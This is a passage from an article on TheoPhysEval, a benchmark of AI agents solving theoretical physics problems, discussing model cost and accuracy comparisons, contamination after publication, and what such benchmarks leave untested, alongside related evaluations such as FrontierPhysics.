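TheoPhysEval can still distinguish between weaker models and compare models on cost. Every agent solved ten of the problems in both conditions, but only Astra or Opus solved another eight, and DeepSeek and GLM each have more than 20 left to solve in either condition. With search, DeepSeek used 27 times as many tokens as Astra and cost a third as much, but it solved little more than half the problems. Gemini was cheaper than Astra per problem but slightly more expensive per correct answer, at $2.79 against $2.37. A new model that matched Astra's accuracy for a few cents would be a clear advance, even with no room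 left for higher scores.

Such comparisons will be less reliable for models trained after October 2026 or tested with web search, because the problems and answers are now public. However, publication lets outsiders check the reference solutions, which they cannot do for CritPt because its solutions are private.

TheoPhysEval also leaves much of research untested, because someone has already chosen each question and made it precise. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked for new problems, the agents tend to focus on details that physicists find dull. The team has no measurements to support these impressions and accepts that other researchers' experiences may differ.

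Sous, a co-author of the Yale audit, gives an example of what such problems leave out. In 1983, Robert Laughlin explained the fractional quantum Hall effect, which involves vast numbers of interacting electrons, by guessing the form of their wavefunction from its symmetry and limiting behaviour. No computer could calculate it directly. A benchmark could have asked a model to work out the consequences of Laughlin's wavefunction, but the prompt would have had to give away his main idea.

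*FrontierPhysics* (2026) evaluates agents on longer tasks that cover physics research from start to finish. Astra at its highest setting averaged 1.7 hours and $27 per task, more than ten times its cost per problem on TheoPhysEval.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* uses another approach, in machine learning. An agent investigates the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result, so the question doesn't need a single correct answer. This tests whether the agent can turn a broad question into a workable study, but the agent still receives a question that experts considered worth asking.
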